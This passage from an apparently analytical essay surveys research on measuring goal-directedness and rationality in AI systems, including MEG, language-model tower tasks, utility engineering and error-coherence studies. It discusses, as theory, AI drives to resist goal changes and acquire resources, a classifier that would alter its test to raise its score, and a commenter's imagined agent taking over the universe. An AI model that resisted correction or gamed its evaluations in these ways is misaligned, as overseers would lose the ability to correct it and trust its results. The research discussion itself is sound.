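This test works better for beginners than Shah's does. If we changed the rules of chess so that the player who gets checkmated wins, a beginner would start exposing her king, though probably not in the best way. She would adapt, even though we couldn't predict her moves by working out the best ones. The test still requires some ability, because she has to learn about the change and understand why it matters. Kenton and colleagues also assume that every agent responds optimally to every change when they prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly.

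The result can also depend on how much we include in the system. If we replace a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems that stop learning after training. The finished system usually won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, but the training process would have produced a different system if the change had been present during training.

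### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, where entropy is a measure of randomness. To calculate MEG, we first choose a utility function that the agent might be pursuing. For each achievable level of expected utility, we find the most random policy that reaches it. We then find which of these policies best predicts the agent's actual behaviour. MEG is how much better that policy predicts the behaviour than the assumption that the agent picks its actions at random.

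Using the *most random* policy avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. Suppose there is cheese behind one of three doors, and a mouse picks that door 80% of the time. The most random policy with this success rate picks each of the other doors 10% of the time. Any other split would assume that the mouse prefers one wrong door to the other.

For a single decision with n options, the formula is

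$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\pi'(a)-\log\tfrac1n\right]$$

where π is the agent's real policy, a is the action it takes, and Π<sub>U</sub> is the set of most random policies, one for each level of success. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over what the agent really does, and the logarithms are natural. If there are several decisions, we add up the terms for each. The policies in Π<sub>U</sub> all have the same form:

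$$\pi_\beta(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

Here U(a) is the expected utility of action a, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the agent picks its better options. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β increases, it picks the best option more and more often. If β is negative, it favours the worse options.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We need the β that makes the predicted probability of going to the cheese 0.8:

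$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}=0.8,\quad\text{so}\quad e^{2\beta}=4\quad\text{and}\quad\beta=\log 2$$

The average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual moves is

$$0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2=-0.50$$

Random guessing would give log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction has an infinite β and is always right, so the average logarithm is 0 and the MEG is 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

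A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because a policy with an infinitely negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes some sense, since missing the cheese every time by accident is as hard as finding it every time. They also suggest, as an option, giving a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

Conveniently, doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the MEG score unchanged, and an agent scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. However, unlike Kenton and colleagues' experiment, MEG has trouble separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through some earlier state, its score for the earlier state will be at least as high as its score for the outcome.

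MEG doesn't measure goal-directedness separately from ability either. Suppose one mouse badly wants the cheese but has a cold, so it goes the wrong way 20% of the time. Another has a perfect nose but loses interest and wanders off 20% of the time. MEG gives both mice a score of 0.19.

The difficulty of the task also affects the score. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best policy had a MEG of 37.8. When they extended the goal to four squares, the best policy scored 18.9. This policy was still perfect, but the task had become easier, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed.

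In the same grid, the score also depended heavily on the kind of mistakes an agent made. A policy that made a wrong or random move about 10% of the time scored only 2.4 on the goal it was designed to serve. This is probably because the formula for π<sub>β</sub> predicts that an agent will make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this policy was just as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. When MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, they found one that differed from the intended goal and raised the score to 26.1.

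### How much of its ability does a language model use?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability directly. They define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They first estimate how well a model would do if it used all its relevant abilities, and then see how close it comes:

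$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability}-\text{random result}}$$

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than random choice. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random choice produces a 15 cm tower on average. A model that could build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one scores 0.5. A less able model that also builds a 16 cm tower, the tallest it can, scores 1.

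The tasks involved three to five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height (0.9 cm for a 9 cm block). Averaging four measurements halves this standard deviation. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's measuring ability by separately asking it to find the height of one block. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, with the model choosing blocks using estimates with the same errors.

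In the second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers that were as equal as possible. In the third, it had to build these towers one move at a time. Each move had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The fourth task combined all of this with unknown heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

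The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't, and then built poor towers. In a run of the simplest task, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest tower possible.

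A model's score also differed from its success. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built towers about as well as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building towers in isolation but no better than the others at the whole task.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a machine can have an ability and fail to use it. The score is similar to the 84% given earlier for mail-sorting machine B, which measured how much the machine achieved of what its hardware allowed. But Everitt and colleagues compare a model with what it has already shown it can do, rather than with the best program that could run on the same computer.

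The length of the conversation wasn't the main cause of the low scores. Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues took the three Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than they had on the whole task. A lack of planning ability doesn't seem to explain the scores either. In the logs, the models' plans for combining the subtasks were nearly always sound, though in some tasks the models needed a reminder that their first arrangement might not be the best.

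The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in the simplest task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than it should have, given its measuring ability.

It is less clear that a low score means a lack of *rationality*. Developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly. If a model also has that goal, stopping after one measurement might be a sensible compromise. People similarly do jobs less thoroughly than they could in order to save energy.

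The method also has to assume that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. Suppose a model is equally careless everywhere and measures each block only once, even when measuring is the whole task. We would conclude that it was bad at measuring, predict a poor tower, and give it a goal-directedness score of 1 when the tower was poor. Everitt and colleagues can only estimate ability from what a model does, which already depends partly on how hard it tries.

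### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is very general. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which is whatever turns those goals into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. Together they produce the agent's policy:

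$$p(R)=\pi$$

Suppose we know the policy completely, including what the agent would do in every situation. We still can't work out R, because for *any* reward function there is a planner that would produce the same policy. For example, there are at least four explanations of a mouse that always goes to the cheese:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It takes the best option |
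| To avoid cheese | It takes the worst option |
| Nothing | It follows the rule "go to the cheese" whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves that it makes | It takes the best option |

All four make the same predictions, so watching the mouse for longer won't help us choose between them. Asking a person what she wants doesn't solve the problem either. Her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always takes the worst option for her goals would presumably describe those goals wrongly.

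Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that Occam's razor doesn't rule out the absurd explanations. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure of program length that Legg and Hutter used. Suppose a person's policy takes a million bits to describe. Any explanation of it must take about a million bits or more, because a short extra program can work out the policy from the explanation. The explanation "she wants nothing and follows this policy" takes only a few bits more than the policy itself, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

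The idea that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want does equally well. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi$$

We can turn any sensible explanation into this one by adding two minus signs, so the two have nearly the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include exactly how irrational the person is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants what she gets or is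 trying and failing to avoid it.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one that expresses the sensible explanation as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of simplicity that include computing time, and find that the "wants nothing" explanation still does well.

The mouse that avoids cheese was a small version of this problem. In the formula for π<sub>β</sub>, β and U appear only as a product, so the predictions stay the same if we change the sign of both, or if we double U and halve β. A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might therefore want it mildly and choose reliably, or want it a lot and choose unreliably. If rationality is β, we can't measure it from behaviour until we have decided how much the mouse wants the cheese.

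### Which assumptions would help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or about rationality that we can't get from observation alone. They don't conclude that such inference is hopeless. Human beings must already share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want and when they are making a mistake.

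One simple assumption is that agents do better than chance by their own standards. This rules out the interpretation that a mouse wants to avoid cheese and always fails. The assumption will occasionally be wrong, since a gambler with a bad system may do worse than he would by betting at random. But, as Davidson argued, it is hard to see how we could interpret anybody without something like it.

Many methods for inferring goals make the stronger assumption that agents choose by the formula for π<sub>β</sub> with a positive β. This works well if mistakes are random, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose a man intends to save money each month but always spends it on the first day. Under the formula, his failure is strong evidence that he doesn't want to save. Researchers have tried to correct for this by building particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much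 weight to the present. That can work when we already know which biases to look for.

We could also assume that an agent makes the best use of its limited computing power, as resource rationality does. This would explain many apparent mistakes without attributing strange goals to the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this could be done for people in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution optimises for, which they do not.

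Another option is to require that goals concern results, not the actions themselves. MacDermott and colleagues do this by not letting an agent's utility depend on its actions. Otherwise every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score, for the same reason that the twitching robot maximises its own utility function. The requirement excludes the mouse that wants to make exactly the moves it makes, but not the one that wants to avoid cheese. It also makes MEG hard to apply to chatbots, because their actions are the text they write, and we would have to measure the effects of that text on something else.

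I think Everitt and colleagues' assumption is one of the most useful, because they only need to assume that a model tries at least as hard in the small tasks as in the large one, not know exactly how hard it tries in any of them. If they are wrong about a particular model, the error may show up in the score, since a score well above 1 would mean that they had underestimated what the model could do.

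### Looking inside

The same behaviour can fit opposite goals, but behaviour isn't the only possible evidence of what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting as though he holds that pair. She might call his bet because she wants to win money and is relying on the odds, or because she is in love with Bob, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

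If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to tell which of two versions she was. One would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was more than half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *less* than half. This would work as long as the variable called "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, but the variables in a brain or a neural network aren't labelled.

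Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness in a network's internal activity. They reasoned that an agent rewarded in only a few situations has to plan further ahead than one rewarded all the time. They trained versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, some using every token (a word-like unit) of the answer and others using only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier given the models' internal activations could generally tell these versions apart, even when they had trained on a different set of problems.

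This shows that the kind of training has a detectable effect, but that effect may have little to do with goals. A model that learns from one unit of each answer gets less feedback, but that doesn't obviously require it to plan further ahead.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard report a less successful attempt. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to work out from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for a goal to have a recognisable form inside them.

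That conclusion seems too strong. Weights are the fixed settings of a network, while activations are what it computes from a particular input. Networks with very different weights may compute similar things, so a classifier that reads activations, as Xu and Rivera's does, may succeed where one that reads weights fails.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument that looking inside a system may not be enough to identify its goal. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its brain would then represent yellow things but not cheese, and whether it was looking for cheese would depend partly on which things around it were yellow. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells seem to track progress through a task without representing the particular goal at the end. A search for a representation of the goal in such a mouse's brain could fail even though the mouse reliably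 reaches the goal.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim is that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model we use to describe it, rather than a property that the system has on its own.

They argue for this partly from the problem of how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might want to eat now, or to stop another mouse from eating. We can keep adding conditions like these for ever, and many of the resulting goals will fit the mouse's behaviour so far equally well.

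The cliff experiment has the same problem. When the goal covered four squares, the real goal scored 18.9, but the best utility function the neural network found scored 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its goal seemed to be only those squares.

One reply is that we can usually distinguish two descriptions by changing the circumstances. We could block the nearest goal squares and see whether the agent goes to the others, or replace a mouse's cheese with bread. There will always be finer descriptions that we haven't tested, but this is true of most measurements. We can also compare how well the mouse's behaviour fits "wants cheese" and "wants food" without assuming that what it wants has one perfectly precise description.

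Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a maze that contains no cheese. No strategy is better at getting cheese there than wandering at random, so they argue that every mouse in the maze is equally goal-directed towards cheese. But MEG gives all these mice a score of 0. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, and a mouse's behaviour in a maze without cheese provides little evidence about whether it wants cheese.

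A third example involves two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff. What each mouse should do depends on what the other is trying to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit on measures that treat one agent at a time, especially for AI systems that interact with people and with each other. But it doesn't show there is nothing to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that these measures may be useful tools, provided researchers are open about their assumptions.

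*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that whether a system is an agent depends on choices that we have to make because the system doesn't settle them. The paper takes an agent to be something that is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. It argues that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires such a choice, and it calls the whole set of choices a reference frame.

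For example, we have to decide where the agent ends. A stick in someone's hand might be part of the person or part of the world, depending on how she uses it. We also have to decide what counts as adapting. If a thermostat heats a cold room and stops when the room is warm, we could say that it adapts to the temperature or that it follows one fixed rule. And since every behaviour maximises some reward function, we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof for later work.

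Much of this seems right, and it explains some of the disagreements above. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test depends on the variables we choose, and the thermostat counts as an agent under it when we include its designers. But a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. The speed of a passenger walking along a train depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or to the ground. Once we choose, there is a right answer, and we can calculate one speed from the other.

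The comparison isn't perfect, because nobody has a rule for converting a degree of goal-directedness from one frame to another. The choice of frame may also be less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues say. They mention one principle, based on Dennett's work, of preferring frames that help us predict or explain more. This principle could rule out a frame in which a stone wants to convince everyone that it is a stone.

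Measuring intelligence raises the same difficulty, since Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine. If dependence on a frame meant that goal-directedness didn't exist, it would cast doubt on the existence of intelligence too. For both, we can be most confident about comparisons that hold in every frame anyone would want to use. A person is more goal-directed than a stone in all of them, but how a thermostat or a language model compares may depend on the frame.

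## Do systems become more rational as they become more capable?

We may be able to tell whether systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, even if we can't say exactly how rational a particular system is. If they do, intelligence and rationality could be different concepts and still usually occur together in practice. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2019) named the idea that more capable systems tend to be more rational the convergent rationality thesis. He suspected that it lay behind many disagreements about the dangers of AI, but warned that he hadn't formulated it well enough for it to count as a real thesis.

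### A classifier that leaves its test alone

Krueger's main example is a program that learns to classify things. Suppose it labels photographs as cats or dogs, and 5% of the photographs are so blurred that nobody could do better than guess. The best possible predictions would then be right about 97.5% of the time. But if the test contained only cats, the program could score 100% by always answering "cat". A program that maximised its score by any means would therefore alter the test if it could. Krueger reported that ordinary learning algorithms don't seem to do this, even when they can. When a reader asked for an example, Krueger cited his own unpublished work and a paper with a similar experiment.

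We could say the program doesn't know about this strategy or doesn't care about it. Krueger suggests we could also call it irrational, because its design makes it miss or avoid an excellent way of raising its score. On a strong version of the thesis, the program would become more rational with enough computing power and training, and would start altering the test.

Whether leaving the test alone is irrational depends on the program's goal. Training adjusts the program to make it more accurate, but that doesn't mean accuracy is its goal. Its goal, if it has one, might be to give each photograph the right label, and swapping the photographs wouldn't help with that. Since every behaviour maximises some utility function, the example shows a gap between ability and rationality only if we have independent grounds for thinking that the program's goal is a high score.

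Krueger himself suspected that the strong version was false. He thought that imperfectly rational agents would sometimes try to become more rational, but that there might be limits to how far self-improvement could take them. He compared this to counting, where you will never reach ω, the first infinite number, if you start at 1 and keep adding 1, but you can go on to ω + 1 if you start at ω. In the same way, an agent might be able to reach some kinds of reasoning only if it started out with something close to them.

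One commenter described an agent that might be stuck below such a ceiling. At noon it cares only about what happens before one o'clock, and at half past twelve it will care only about what happens before half past one. If it builds a successor at noon, it will want the successor to care only about the hour from noon to one, as it does. The successor's preferences no longer shift, but they are still short-sighted. The commenter imagined it taking over the universe aeons later and devoting everything to time travel, in case it could still affect that hour. Krueger agreed that some kinds of irrationality would survive self-improvement in this way. He also thought that random changes, followed by selection, might push AI systems past boundaries they would never choose to cross.

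Rohin Shah asked Krueger whether "rational" meant anything more here than "competently goal-directed". Krueger thought it did. He would hesitate to call an agent highly rational if it could consider only a narrow range of hypotheses, even if it pursued its goal with superhuman skill. His other example was an agent that always looks a million years ahead and no further. Its preferences are inconsistent over time, because each year it starts to care about a later year that it had ignored before.

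Shah at first saw nothing irrational in this, because he was imagining an agent whose million years ended on a fixed date. Once they had cleared that up, he agreed that an agent with a moving horizon was less rational, but he thought it was also less competently goal-directed, because it might spend resources now that it will later wish it had saved. So this example didn't separate rationality from competent goal-directedness. The narrow range of hypotheses is a better candidate, because such an agent may do very well in every situation it meets. However, it would presumably do worse in a situation that its hypotheses didn't cover, and Shah could count that as a limit on its competence.

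### Money pumps

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument that advanced AI systems would tend to become more rational. He argued that, whatever their goals, they would tend to develop drives that include improving themselves, acting rationally, protecting their goals from change and acquiring resources. An agent with a goal has a reason to drop habits that waste opportunities to achieve it. Krueger objected that this argument assumes the system is already rational enough to notice the waste and act on it.

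Inconsistent preferences are one possible source of waste. Consider again the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Suppose she has a glass of water and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. A trader swaps her water for coffee, then the coffee for tea, then the tea for water. She now has the water she started with and is 30 cents poorer. After 100 rounds she will have lost $30. Philosophers call this a money pump.

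A capable agent would presumably notice that a trader was exploiting its inconsistent preferences, but it could refuse to deal with the trader, which might take less effort than making all its preferences consistent. Krueger thought that arguments of this kind were weak in a complex world, where communicating and processing information take significant resources. If an agent rarely meets such traders, its losses to them may be smaller than the resources it would need to find and remove its inconsistencies.

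Many writers on AI safety have made a stronger claim. They say that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when another available strategy would be better in some way and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite shows this.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, shows that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. It doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that a policy avoids being worse than some alternative if and only if it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities, but it assumes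 that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete.

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley argues that an agent can also have what he calls a preferential gap. Suppose somebody has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it, just as it would settle a choice between two pots of $10. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. We can't represent her preferences with a utility function, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

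She too seems open to a money pump, since she might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg, which would leave her a dollar worse off. But Thornley points out that she can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg with the dollar, so she won't accept the egg alone. This policy never makes her act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. So an agent can avoid such losses without maximising expected utility.

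Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face and can predict its own later choices. It also assumes that the agent's preferences aren't circular, so the policy doesn't help the tea drinker. Some defenders of coherence theorems reply that they use the phrase more loosely, to mean only that an agent that avoids harming itself in some particular way must be consistent in some particular way. Several theorems do show this, but this weaker claim gives us much less reason to expect a very capable system to become an expected-utility maximiser.

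### Agents that correct themselves

A commenter called dxu gave a different argument on Krueger's post, one that doesn't involve a trader. Suppose an agent is perfectly rational except that its designers have made it certain that 51 is prime. It can't correct this mistake by learning, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. Suppose it then builds a successor. The agent has no reason to build in the belief about 51, since it thinks any intelligent agent could work out that 51 is prime. The successor does the division and finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so it doesn't share its predecessor's mistake.

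The argument works best if the agent never tests its successor. An agent that is certain 51 is prime might test its successor before relying on it, get the answer that 51 equals 3 × 17, and conclude that the successor is faulty. Self-correction is more likely when a mistake doesn't affect how the agent judges the correction. dxu also admitted that the agents in these examples were almost perfectly rational to begin with, and that the reasoning might not apply to agents that are as hard to describe in these terms as people are.

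Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted the convergent rationality thesis, which says that systems tend towards judging every action by its results. He pictured the possible sets of goals and inclinations as points on a flat plain, with no basin for systems to roll into. A system might drift across the plain as it learned or rewrote itself, but nothing would push it in one direction rather than another.

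After reading dxu's examples, Byrnes listed some exceptions. If AI systems copied themselves and competed, selection would favour goals that helped them spread. If an AI wrote its own successors, it might favour goals that were easy to program. He also expected an agent with a goal about the state of the world to find and erase irrational habits that got in its way, but he didn't count this as an exception because the goal would stay the same. So he and dxu agree about instrumental rationality in agents that already have such goals, but Byrnes denies that systems without such goals will tend to acquire them.

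Shah similarly thought the thesis was true only to the extent that people build goal-directed agents, and he gave Google Maps as an example of a useful system to which it doesn't apply. He expected people to build such agents anyway, because they know of no other way to get AI systems to do what they want. Krueger considered this a larger source of risk than convergent rationality, but a separate one, since it depends on what the builders want and not on what happens to a system as it becomes more capable.

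### Learned optimisers and design choices

Systems might also develop goals that nobody intended. Krueger thought the best argument for this came from work on learned optimisation by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. If a task is complicated enough, the simplest program that does it well may work by searching for good options. A table of moves is practical for noughts and crosses, which has only a few thousand positions. No table could cover chess, but a program that searches for good moves can be quite short. Training that favours simple solutions might therefore produce an internal optimiser, and a classifier could become a little more like an agent as its task became harder.

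Byrnes accepted that this could happen but saw no reason to think it was more likely than chance. He also noted that carrying out a behaviour is usually easier than pursuing a goal, so many parts of a large system may only carry out behaviours. The argument is more plausible for tasks that require long plans than for labelling photographs, where there is little to search for. Even for tasks that require long plans, the argument is only a reason to expect systems to search, and a system can search thoroughly for the wrong thing or ignore what it finds.

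Krueger doubted the thesis mainly because rationality seems to be "more or less a design choice". Programmers can make an agent that ignores the future, or give it a false picture of its environment that it can't revise. If they do, more computing power may simply make the agent better at pursuing short-term rewards in an imaginary world.

Such limits don't always hold. OpenAI once trained a simulated robot whose controller had no memory, and its researchers came to believe that the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms, which nobody had planned. Training rewarded success, and remembering things helped the robot succeed. This shows that training can produce a workaround for a missing ability. It is weaker evidence that training would remove a false belief or a short planning horizon, since an agent that doesn't care about next year gets no benefit from planning for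 it.

### Preferences in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the thesis on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Then they looked for a utility function that would predict each model's choices, allowing for some randomness.

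If a model decided every pair by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. A utility function also predicted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones, and the more capable models' preferences between gambles were closer to expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

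This is some of the best evidence for a link between capability and coherence. But a larger model might give more consistent answers only because it has learned more about how people usually rank things. Most people would rather save a life than receive a small sum of money, and a model that has learned this will rank many outcomes consistently even if it has no goals of its own. The open-ended questions help a little, because they test whether the same ranking shows up when the model isn't choosing between A and B. But the models still only had to name an option, not act to bring it about.

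One of Mazeika and colleagues' results counts against convergence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts later. As models got larger, a hyperbolic curve fit their choices better and an exponential curve fit them worse. Hyperbolic discounting can reverse preferences as time passes. Suppose a model divides the value of any payment by 1 + 0.2*n*, where *n* is the number of months until it arrives. Offered $1,000 now or $1,150 in a month, it takes the $1,000, because the later payment's discounted value is only $958. Offered the same amounts in 12 and 13 months, it chooses the $1,150, because the discounted values are $294 and $319. When the twelfth month arrives, it switches to the $1,000. Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal. People discount hyperbolically too, so the larger models may have become more like people in this respect rather than more rational.

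Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, questioned whether these preferences belong to the model. They had five models choose among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no particular job. Each model made 122,500 choices.

The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another also varied, and for a typical pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Among the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least. With only five models, this is a weak sign that more capable models have less stable preferences, but it is not what we would expect from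 the convergent rationality thesis.

It also isn't clear that a model is irrational if its choices change with the context. A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what such a post would say, and a good writer's choices should differ between a post and a news article. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it thinks the user expects. Either way, a utility function measured in one context may not help much in predicting what the model will do in another.

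A smaller study found less coherence than Mazeika and colleagues did. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas and checked whether the choices in each set fitted a single ranking of moral principles. They did in 36 of the 60 cases, but the model also followed the ranking decisively, choosing the same way at least nine times out of ten, in only 8. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. People and models alike may find conflicts between moral principles harder to rank than outcomes like gaining a parrot or losing money.

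### Do mistakes become more consistent?

Instead of preferences, we could look at errors. A system that is pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a muddled system will go wrong in many different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

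Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have nothing in common.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because long attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than short ones, although they were about equally accurate. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent acting in the world often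 can't go back and try again.

The effect of size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of highly capable AI systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a goal that nobody intended.

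RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments, larger models were equally coherent or more so. He also thought that the definition had little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. We can see why by imagining two models that estimate the length of a plank measuring 100 cm:

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
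| Small model | 88 or 92, equally often | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Large model | 100 or 102, equally often | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The large model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is much higher because its bias is nearly zero. A model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would score 0% error-incoherence, or perfect coherence. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would predict the same results.

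So we can infer little about rationality from the finding about size. The finding about length is more useful, particularly the comparison of attempts at the same question. Ideally, a rational agent with limited resources would stop thinking when more thought no longer improved its answer, but these models sometimes reasoned for longer and gave less consistent answers that were no more accurate.

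### Tests of economic rationality

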